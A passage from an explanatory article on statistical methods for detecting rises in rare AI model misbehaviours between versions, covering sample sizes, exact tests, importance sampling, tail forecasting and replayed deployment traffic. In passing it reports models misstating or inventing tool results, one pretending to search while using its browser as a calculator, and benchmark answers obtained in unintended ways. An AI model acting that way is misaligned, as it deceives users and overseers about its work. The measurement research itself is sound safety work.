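- GPT-5.6 Luna's result on gore differed as well, but the table shows an improvement.

The fall in the self-harm score is large, since unacceptable replies became three times as common. But OpenAI scored individual messages, and if its test treated messages from the same conversation as independent, it overstated the statistical significance. OpenAI also reports no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in live traffic, and says it will investigate the discrepancy. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI built the simulated conversations around cases that earlier models handled badly. Most live conversations are easier, so a rise in an uncommon failure is hard to detect among them.

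The word "significantly" can add to the confusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, describes it as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which could mean that the difference is statistically significant or just that the model is much safer.

Some published scores change for reasons unrelated to sampling. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. A confidence interval around the original score would not have revealed the mistake.

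Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports another such correction. The model originally scored 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic then improved its cheating detection, found 9 more answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways, and marked them wrong, which lowered the score to 74.01%. Nine answers changed the score by 0.71 points, so the test has roughly 1,270 questions and the score has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

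The correction is smaller than the standard error, but it always lowers the score, so comparing the new figure with an older model's uncorrected score would be unfair to the new model. Anthropic re-verified only its best-scoring single-agent setup, and the other setups' scores may still include credit for answers that the new method would reject. The best score among several setups is also likely to be somewhat inflated by luck. Comparing it with another version's score is fair only if that version had the same number of tries.

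## How many samples does it take to see a rare behaviour become more common?

Suppose the developer also checks whether her model reveals one user's private data to another, and neither version does so on any of the 400 prompts. The usual standard error is then zero, but a harmful behaviour can be too rare to appear in 400 answers and still affect many users.

### What zero cases can rule out

If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent answers contain no case is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

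(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

The limit is 0.75% after 400 clean answers and 0.3% after 1,000, which would still allow up to 300,000 cases in 100 million conversations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

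To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 answers with no cases. This is unlikely unless the true rate is far below the limit. A version with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would produce no cases in 30,000 answers only 22% of the time.

The rule assumes she fixed the number of answers in advance. Suppose she finds one case in the first 30,000 and extends the test to 47,400 answers, where a single case would also give an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. If a second case turns up, she extends it again, to 63,000. With these extensions, a version whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 9% of the time instead of 5%.

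*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the probability that the next output contains a *kind* of failure that has not appeared before. The limit stays valid however often a developer checks it, and she can use it without listing the failures in advance. She still needs a way to recognize a failure and decide whether it is new.

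### Sample sizes for a rise

Showing that a rare behaviour has become more common takes many more answers than finding one case. Suppose the rate rises from *p* to *rp*. For rare behaviours, the variance of a single score, *p*(1 − *p*), is almost equal to *p*. With *n* separate answers from each version, the variance of the difference is therefore about (*p* + *rp*)/*n*. Putting this into the general sample-size formula, with 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, gives

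*n* ≈ 7.85 (*r* + 1) / ( *p* (*r* − 1)² )

where 7.85 is 2.80² before rounding. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 answers per version:

| Old rate | Doubles | Rises fivefold | Rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,350 | 294* | 107* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 2,940* | 1,070* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 29,400* | 10,700* |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 294,000* | 107,000* |
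| 1 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million | 2.94 million* | 1.07 million* |
| Expected cases, old and new | 24 and 47 | 3 and 15 | 1 and 11 |

The last row is the same for every old rate because the number of cases is what matters. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that *N* random samples contain only about *Np* cases of a behaviour with rate *p*. Collecting enough cases therefore takes more answers when the behaviour is rarer.

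The asterisks mark sample sizes at which the developer should expect fewer than five cases from the old version, too few for the normal approximation. These sizes are still usable for planning, since an exact calculation raises them by only 2 to 5%. But the approximation can give misleading p-values when counts are this low. If one version has four cases and the other has none, it gives a p-value of 0.046, while an exact test gives 0.125.

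The formula requires large samples at the rates seen in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used AI judges to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The table lists some of their rates per 100,000 replies for two successive OpenAI models, with the number of replies the formula requires to detect a true change of that size.

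| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 | 11,000 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 39.0 | 99,000 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | 590,000 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 million |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 million |

Williams and colleagues had data from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Those samples are more than enough to detect the first two changes but too small to detect the last two reliably.

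Measuring a rare behaviour's rate precisely also takes many samples. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million samples, which would contain about 100 cases.

### An exact test for small counts

Suppose the developer collects 100,000 answers from each version and finds 3 cases of the behaviour from the old version and 8 from the new one. If the true rates are equal, each of the 11 cases is equally likely to have come from either version, so she can use the coin-tossing calculation from McNemar's test. The chance of eight or more heads in 11 tosses is 11.3%, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.23.

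This test is exact because it takes the total of 11 cases as given. The total depends on how common the behaviour is overall, which she doesn't know. But once the total is fixed, the probability of each possible split between two equally bad versions is the same however common the behaviour is.

The test also works for samples of different sizes. If the 3 old cases had come from 300,000 answers, the new version would have supplied a quarter of all the answers, so under equal rates each case would have a 1 in 4 chance of coming from it. Doubling the probability of 8 or more out of 11 then gives a p-value of 0.002. Extra answers from the old version are therefore useful even when she cannot get more from the new one.

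The same calculation gives an interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one. If the old version gives 3 cases and the new one gives 8 in samples of the same size, the estimated ratio is 2.7, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 16. If one version has no cases, the estimated ratio is zero or infinite. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues that such data can still be clear evidence of a difference. For example, if the old version gives no cases and the new one gives 6, the p-value is 0.03 and the 95% interval for the ratio starts at 1.2.

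A large ratio can depend on very few cases. Williams and colleagues report that extremist content became 18 times as common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, rising from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies. A rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is one case in a million replies, so unless they scored many millions of replies, they found only a handful of cases from GPT-5, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly.

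### Intervals at low counts and the choice of prior

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier medical work that recommends exact intervals and the rule of three for rare or unobserved events. Bayesian intervals are another option, but they depend heavily on the prior when counts are this low. The table gives 95% intervals for the rate per 100,000 answers, based on a sample of 100,000 answers. If the sample contains no cases, the table gives a one-sided upper limit.

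| Method | No cases | 3 cases | 8 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | up to 3.0 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | up to 3.0 | 1.1 to 8.8 | 4.1 to 15.8 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | up to 1.9 | 0.8 to 8.0 | 3.8 to 15.1 |
| Bayesian, prior worth 2 cases in 200,000 answers | up to 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.4 | 1.6 to 5.7 |

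The last column fits a real measurement. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 answers from one fine-tuned model. Even with that many answers, the upper end of the exact interval is more than four times the lower end.

The exact interval and the first Bayesian one have almost the same upper limits because those limits come from similar distributions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for *k* cases in *m* trials as a quantile of the Beta(*k*, *m* − *k* + 1) distribution. The upper limit comes from Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*), which is nearly the distribution that results from treating all rates as equally plausible.

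The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and its average estimate amounts to adding half a case to the count. Williams and colleagues use it to avoid dividing by zero when they compare rates. The prior hardly changes the interval when there are 8 cases, but it lowers the upper limit by a third when there are none.

Using the prior in the last row is equivalent to having already seen 2 cases in 200,000 answers. After 8 new cases in 100,000, the resulting interval ends at 5.7 per 100,000, below the observed rate of 8. If the 2 earlier cases came from the old version, using this prior means assuming that the new version behaves similarly, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

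Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, defend the use of prior information with the example of a new X-ray contrast agent. It caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate. The limit falls to 0.11% under a prior whose mean is the old agent's rate and which gives a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%.

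That limit is lower than the old agent's known rate, although 167 patients given the old agent would usually have had no reactions either. The reassurance comes mostly from the prior, which gave the new agent a nearly 90% chance of being safer before anyone had tried it. Winkler and colleagues are right that a developer should use what she knows, but for a safety decision she should also show the exact interval, so that others can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

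They also warn against treating an upper limit as the best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their average estimate of that rate. The upper limit might seem the cautious choice, but it made the disorder look less likely.

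### Pairing and repeated answers

Pairing reduces noise only when both versions fail on some of the same prompts. If they never do, every failure falls on a discordant prompt, and McNemar's exact test becomes the coin-tossing test above. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 answers, independently of the prompt, would both fail on about one prompt in 100 million.

How often responses to the same prompt fail together depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability". They note that risk is often concentrated in the prompts with the highest probabilities. But many of the prompts they tested had probabilities below 1%, and such small risks can add up across a large deployment.

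The table shows three ways an old version could have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer collects 235,000 answers from the old version, either one to each of 235,000 prompts or ten to each of 23,500. The last column assumes that the failure rate doubles in the new version and that each prompt gets one answer from each version.

| Where the old version fails | Correlation between answers to one prompt | Value of ten answers to each of 23,500 prompts | Variance removed by pairing |
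|---|---|---|---|
| Always, on 1 prompt in 10,000 | 1 | 23,500 separate prompts | 67% |
| 10% of the time, on 1 prompt in 1,000 | 0.1 | 124,000 separate prompts | 13% |
| Equally often on every prompt | 0 | 235,000 separate prompts | 0% |

In the first row, the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on, and on as many new ones. In the other two rows, it fails on the same prompts as the old version, but twice as often. Pairing helps most when sampling repeated answers to the same prompt adds no information, and it removes little of the noise when even the risky prompts rarely cause a failure.

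Concentrated failures also make the rule of three unreliable for repeated answers to the same prompts. In the first row, 23,500 prompts would include no risky prompt about 10% of the time. The developer would then see 235,000 clean answers and calculate an upper limit of 1.3 in 100,000, far below the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts instead gives a safer limit of 1.3 in 10,000.

She can find out which row is closest to her case by rerunning the prompts that failed. The share of reruns that fail again estimates the correlation in the table. Rerunning 24 failed prompts ten times each adds only 240 answers to the 235,000 she has already collected.

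If a prompt is already suspected of triggering the behaviour, the right approach is to sample many answers to it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calculates that it takes about 300 answers to one prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing an output that the model produces 1% of the time. The rule of three gives the same number, since 3 divided by 0.01 is 300.

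### Counting cases in production traffic

Few developers can write 235,000 prompts, but users send a popular product far more than that. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the old version, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new version write the next reply. An AI judge scores these replies before release, and the same judge scores the new version's replies to users after release.

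OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear in only about 10% of samples of a million conversations.

Finding an *unlisted* behaviour takes still more data, because a single case may go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least 10 times in 700,000 conversations. To be 95% sure that the audit had missed none of up to 10 new kinds, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000. If the audit had recognized every case, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for any one kind. The evidence that the audit would notice a behaviour after 10 cases is thin, since it rests on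 one fairly common behaviour.

Changes in users and their topics also confound a comparison of last month's traffic with this month's. The rate of the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked varied more while one version was in use than between successive versions. Part of this variation must be chance, because a week's sample contains few cases of the rarer behaviours. OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time. Even so, a rise after a release is weak evidence against the new version if the rate often rises as much without a release.

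The developer can avoid this by assigning users at random to the old or new version during the same weeks. She should then treat each user as a cluster, because one persistent person can produce many cases. Before release, she can have both versions answer the same saved conversations, which keeps the topics identical.

However, saved conversations don't reproduce all the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model was the same, this was a null test of the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. For disallowed content, the simulation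 correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, but only 8 of the 14 smaller ones.

The data also covered only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. People or automated judges must still separate the real cases from false positives, which can easily outnumber them. Some of the judges needed the model's written reasoning to recognize deception, so they may miss cases if future models reason less openly.

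User complaints can't replace counting failures, because most people who see a failure never report it. Drug regulators have the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and recommends the rule of three when the effect did not appear in trials.

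Waiting for live traffic to reveal a rise also means letting the extra cases happen. However rare the behaviour is, detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 47 cases from the new version, roughly 24 more than the old version would have produced. A developer may accept that for embarrassing answers, but hardly for failures that could kill someone.

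## Which methods estimate rare behaviours with fewer samples?

Detecting that a behaviour's rate has doubled from 1 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 answers per version, because almost none of them show the behaviour. A developer can need fewer answers by sampling more where the behaviour is likely and correcting for that afterwards, or by replacing the count of cases with a finer measure. Researchers have mostly designed these methods to estimate one model's rate, so the developer also has to check whether they work for comparing two versions.

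### Sampling more from risky topics

If every case of a behaviour occurs in a known 1% of traffic, such as conversations that mention another user's account, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is a rate of 1% within that group. A doubling raises the group's rate to 2%, and about 2,300 prompts per version from the group are enough to detect this. Sampling from all traffic would take about 100 times as many.

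In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into groups (strata), measures the rate *p*<sub>*h*</sub> in each one from *n*<sub>*h*</sub> prompts, and weights it by the group's share of traffic, *W*<sub>*h*</sub>:

overall rate = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *W*<sub>*h*</sub> *p*<sub>*h*</sub>, with variance Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *W*<sub>*h*</sub>² *p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>) / *n*<sub>*h*</sub>

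The hundredfold saving depends on the model never failing outside the risky prompts. Suppose the new version still fails on 1% of the risky prompts but now also fails on 1 in 10,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate has almost doubled, but testing the 2,300 risky prompts would not reveal the increase. Detecting the new failures with 80% power would take about 79,000 of the other prompts.

Adding a small sample of the other prompts doesn't help much. If she tests 2,300 of them, each case she finds adds 4.3 in 10,000 to the estimated overall rate, over four times the rate she started with. If she finds none, then by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 13 in 10,000.

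The table shows how quickly the saving disappears when some failures fall outside the known group. It assumes that the rate doubles everywhere and that she splits her prompts optimally between the two groups.

| Share of failures outside the known 1% | Prompts per version | Share of prompts to take from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,300 | 0% |
| 1% | 9,200 | 50% |
| 10% | 39,000 | 77% |
| 50% | 141,000 | 91% |

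For a fixed number of prompts, stratified sampling is most precise when the number drawn from each group is proportional to *W*<sub>*h*</sub>√(*p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>)), where *W*<sub>*h*</sub> is the group's share of all prompts and *p*<sub>*h*</sub> is the rate of the behaviour in that group. The evaluator therefore has to guess the rates in advance. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that she samples every group. Stratified sampling also suits comparisons between versions because the groups depend on what the user wrote, so both versions can answer the same prompts and the same weights apply to both.

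### Measuring probabilities instead of counting cases

The probability of a behaviour can double while the behaviour is still too rare to appear in a sample. If the behaviour is starting an answer with one forbidden word, the developer can run each version once on a prompt and read the word's probability directly from the model's output, for example 0.0001 for the old version and 0.0002 for the new one. The probability of a given longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and computing it also takes only one run.

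This removes the prediction noise but not the data noise, and a few prompts can dominate the average. Suppose the old version has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 on 399 prompts and 1% on one more. If the new version halves the probability on the 399 but raises it to 10% on the last, the average rises sevenfold even though almost every prompt has a lower failure probability. She should compare average probabilities rather than typical ones, and check how much of each average comes from its largest values.

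Most behaviours have no fixed wording, because a model can disclose an address, for example, in many ways. Jones and colleagues used three proxies for a behaviour: the probability of one fixed target answer, the probability of a revealing keyword at its position in that answer, and the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. The first two take little compute, but the third is closer to what a developer wants to know. The first is particularly risky for comparing versions. If retraining changes the model's style, the probability of that exact answer can fall while the model discloses the same information more often in other words.

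Developers have access to their own model's token probabilities, but outsiders have them only if the weights are public or the company's API returns them. In a reasoning model, the probability of an answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so estimating that probability requires sampling many chains of reasoning and averaging the answer's probability across them.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the behaviour is common. It then weights each case by the ratio of its probability under the tested model, *p*(*x*), to its probability under the proposal, *q*(*x*). With *h*(*x*) equal to 1 for a case and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

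estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Suppose the tested model shows the behaviour once in 10,000 answers and the proposal shows it in half of them. If all answers that show the behaviour have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains about 500 that show the behaviour, which gives an estimate of 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001 with a relative standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million answers to be as precise.

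In practice, the weights are far from equal, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens and small differences compound. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one distribution than under the other, the whole answer is about 17,000 times more likely. A single heavily weighted answer can then determine the whole estimate.

The developer can check for this with the effective number of cases, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each case. It equals 100 for 100 equal weights, but falls to 3.9 if one weight is a hundred times as large as each of the others. An AI judge's false positives can also have large weights. In the example, ordinary harmless answers have a weight of about 2, so if the judge wrongly flags one, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate.

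### How well importance sampling has worked on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on small models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were drawn at random from eight artificial distributions. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find tokens that a model chose between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would produce each of these tokens less than once on average.

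Two importance samplers favoured inputs that raised the target token's score. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal values without searching for failing inputs. The better of these split each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones.

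Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods. Of the two samplers, the random walk did better on the larger models, where tokens interact more. Extrapolation may still have an advantage when no search can find a failing input, because importance sampling probably fails in that case. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to true rates for other tokens, which a developer who doesn't know the true rates could not do.

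*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) continues work on this problem with more realistic outputs. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they always chose the most probable token. After 10,000 random answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Two versions can therefore look the same when tested on one answer per request but differ in their rare answers.

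The method samples answers from a modified copy of the tested model that misbehaves more often. To limit the importance weights, it mixes the copy's token probabilities with the original model's. If the original supplies 10% of the mixture, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 10. The method can also switch to the original model partway through an answer, after which the weight stops changing. An automatic procedure chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests.

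Most estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request were close to the rates in 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their check is weak at that level because 10,000 ordinary answers would contain only one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. The researchers excluded requests with no observed cases from the comparison. Some of their published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by counting.

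When another language model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probabilities often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen's probability of a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but a developer still can't learn much about the behaviour in general from a precise estimate for one wording. To compare two versions, she would need estimates for many wordings, with both versions tested on the same ones.

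The method also requires the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that do not reason before answering.

### One sampler for two versions

A developer could draw one set of answers from a proposal distribution and weight it separately by the old and new versions' probabilities. Because both estimates use the same answers, part of the sampling error cancels in their ratio. But a proposal tuned to the old version's failures may miss failures that only the new version produces.

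Suppose the old version discloses private data only by quoting a document, once in 10,000 answers, and the proposal does this in half of its answers. The new version quotes the document just as often, but it also discloses data in summaries once in 10,000 answers. The proposal writes such a summary only once in 100,000 answers. In 99% of samples of 1,000, no summary case appears, so the developer finds no change although the rate has doubled, and the effective number of cases is high. In the other 1%, one summary case with a weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 1%, which is 50times too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average over unlimited repetitions, even though nearly every sample gives a wrong estimate.

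The developer could build a second proposal from the new version and draw half the answers from each proposal, but this would help only if the second proposal produces the new kind of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that results from one search method may not transfer reliably to another, and that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. The developer should therefore keep some ordinary samples from the new version. As before, if 30,000 of them contained no failures, the combined rate of any failures her proposals had missed would be at most about 1 in 10,000.

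Neither Wu and Hilton nor Angell and colleagues measured the error of a ratio between two versions. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the ratio will typically be off by a factor of 2.7, so a doubling would be indistinguishable from noise. The developer could estimate the error by repeating the whole procedure with fresh samples. She should also run a null test that compares two copies of the same version, using separate samples and proposals for each.

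### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When a few prompts account for most of the risk, the largest elicitation probabilities matter more than the average. Jones and colleagues forecast how large the largest probabilities will become when a model receives far more prompts than it was tested on. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which increases with *p* and spreads out the tiny values.

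Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

*S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts with scores above *ψ*. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of *n* prompts, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for *ψ*. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives 1 in a million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000:

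| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000. When they measured the probability of a fixed target answer, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

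The errors were much smaller when they measured elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 answers per prompt, averaging 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But these probabilities were larger, which left less room for error, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the largest one would pass 50% only three times in four. Sampling also requires many answers, since even 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each make 100,000 answers per version. Importance sampling could reduce that number, as Jones et al. and Angell et al. both point out.

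In an experiment that resembled a comparison of versions, Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two models would, at the same cost, write the test prompt with the highest elicitation probability. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. Where the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They therefore seem unlikely to detect a doubling in probability between two versions, although testing both versions on identical prompts should remove some of the noise.

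The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits. If the new version fails on a kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain, the ten highest scores won't reflect those failures.

### Working towards a rare failure in steps

Eshra and colleagues estimate rare behaviours without access to a model's weights or probabilities. Their method, RareTrap, needs a score for how severe each answer is and a way to generate slightly different prompts. A small surrogate model supplies the prompts. A list of 200 random numbers determines a string of 40 of the surrogate's tokens, and changing the numbers slightly gives a similar string.

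The method breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones, a technique that engineers call subset simulation. For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often the open model Qwen3-14B falls into almost pure repetition, on a score from 0 to 1 where 0.99 counts as a failure:

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The most repetitive tenth of the answers scored at least 0.382.
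2. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes and kept only changes whose answers still scored at least 0.382. This gave a new set of 1,000, and its top tenth scored at least 0.566.
3. They repeated the process from there, and the next top tenth scored at least 0.646.
4. In the last set, where every answer scored at least 0.646, 41% reached 0.99.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041. The procedure took 3,700 answers, and ordinary sampling would have found one or two cases in that many. The relative standard error would be about 17% if all the samples were independent, but it is larger in practice because each new prompt resembles the one it came from.

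They tested ten open models for repetition and for answers of at least 20,000 tokens. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for long answers. With the same surrogate, the share of prompts that drew such long answers from the open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so users would not see these rates. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter.

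Changing the surrogate often changed the result drastically. Eshra and colleagues put the largest effect at up to two orders of magnitude, and the biggest in their results is a factor of 59. Two of the open models faced the same two surrogates, so we can see what happens to a comparison between them:

| Behaviour | Surrogate | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen's rate divided by Nemotron's |
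|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long answers | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 7.2% | 55 |
| Very long answers | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67% | 8.6% | 13 |
| Repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| Repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.61% | 0.088% | 0.14 |

The same model was worse with both surrogates, but the size of the gap changed by a factor of four to six. A developer could use RareTrap with a fixed surrogate to learn whether a new version is worse on those prompts, but couldn't use the ratio to predict how much more often users will see the failure.

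RareTrap starts afresh on each version, so the old version's failures do not restrict it. But it can only find failures that it can approach gradually. For example, an answer can be more or less repetitive, but a model either discloses an address or doesn't. If every other answer scores zero, the method has no intermediate scores to guide its search and would miss a sudden new failure. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary sampling in four cases, with five runs of each. They found that the averages agreed, but make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

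### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues sample ordinary traffic without favouring risky prompts, so their simulated deployments save the work of writing prompts but don't reduce the number of answers needed. OpenAI gives the method's limit as 1 in 200,000 messages, which fits the sample size. At that rate, the researchers would expect a single case in the roughly 200,000 conversations they had from each of the three earlier releases.

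Of these methods, only the simulation has a record of predicting changes between versions. It predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content, while OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, did so for only 7. A biased sample of hard prompts can be useful for finding failures but a poor guide to whether they have become more common.

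The simulation predicted the size of a change less accurately than its direction. In 10 of the 12 cases where it got the direction right, the simulated change was smaller than the real one. For instance, hateful content rose 1.7-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in the simulation, but 3.3-fold in real use. Part of this gap is expected because the cases were picked for their large changes, which chance tends to exaggerate.

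Across all 20 behaviours, half of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rates, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. That is precise enough to detect many large changes, but not to reliably detect a doubling. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation predicted rates better overall than assuming no change since GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold, the changes a developer most needs to know about.

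Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

To measure rarer behaviours, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. A developer could do this with the stratified formula above, running both versions on the same saved conversations. But if the new version has a tool that the old one lacked, the saved conversations contain no requests written for that tool, so reweighting them cannot show how the new version fails on such requests.
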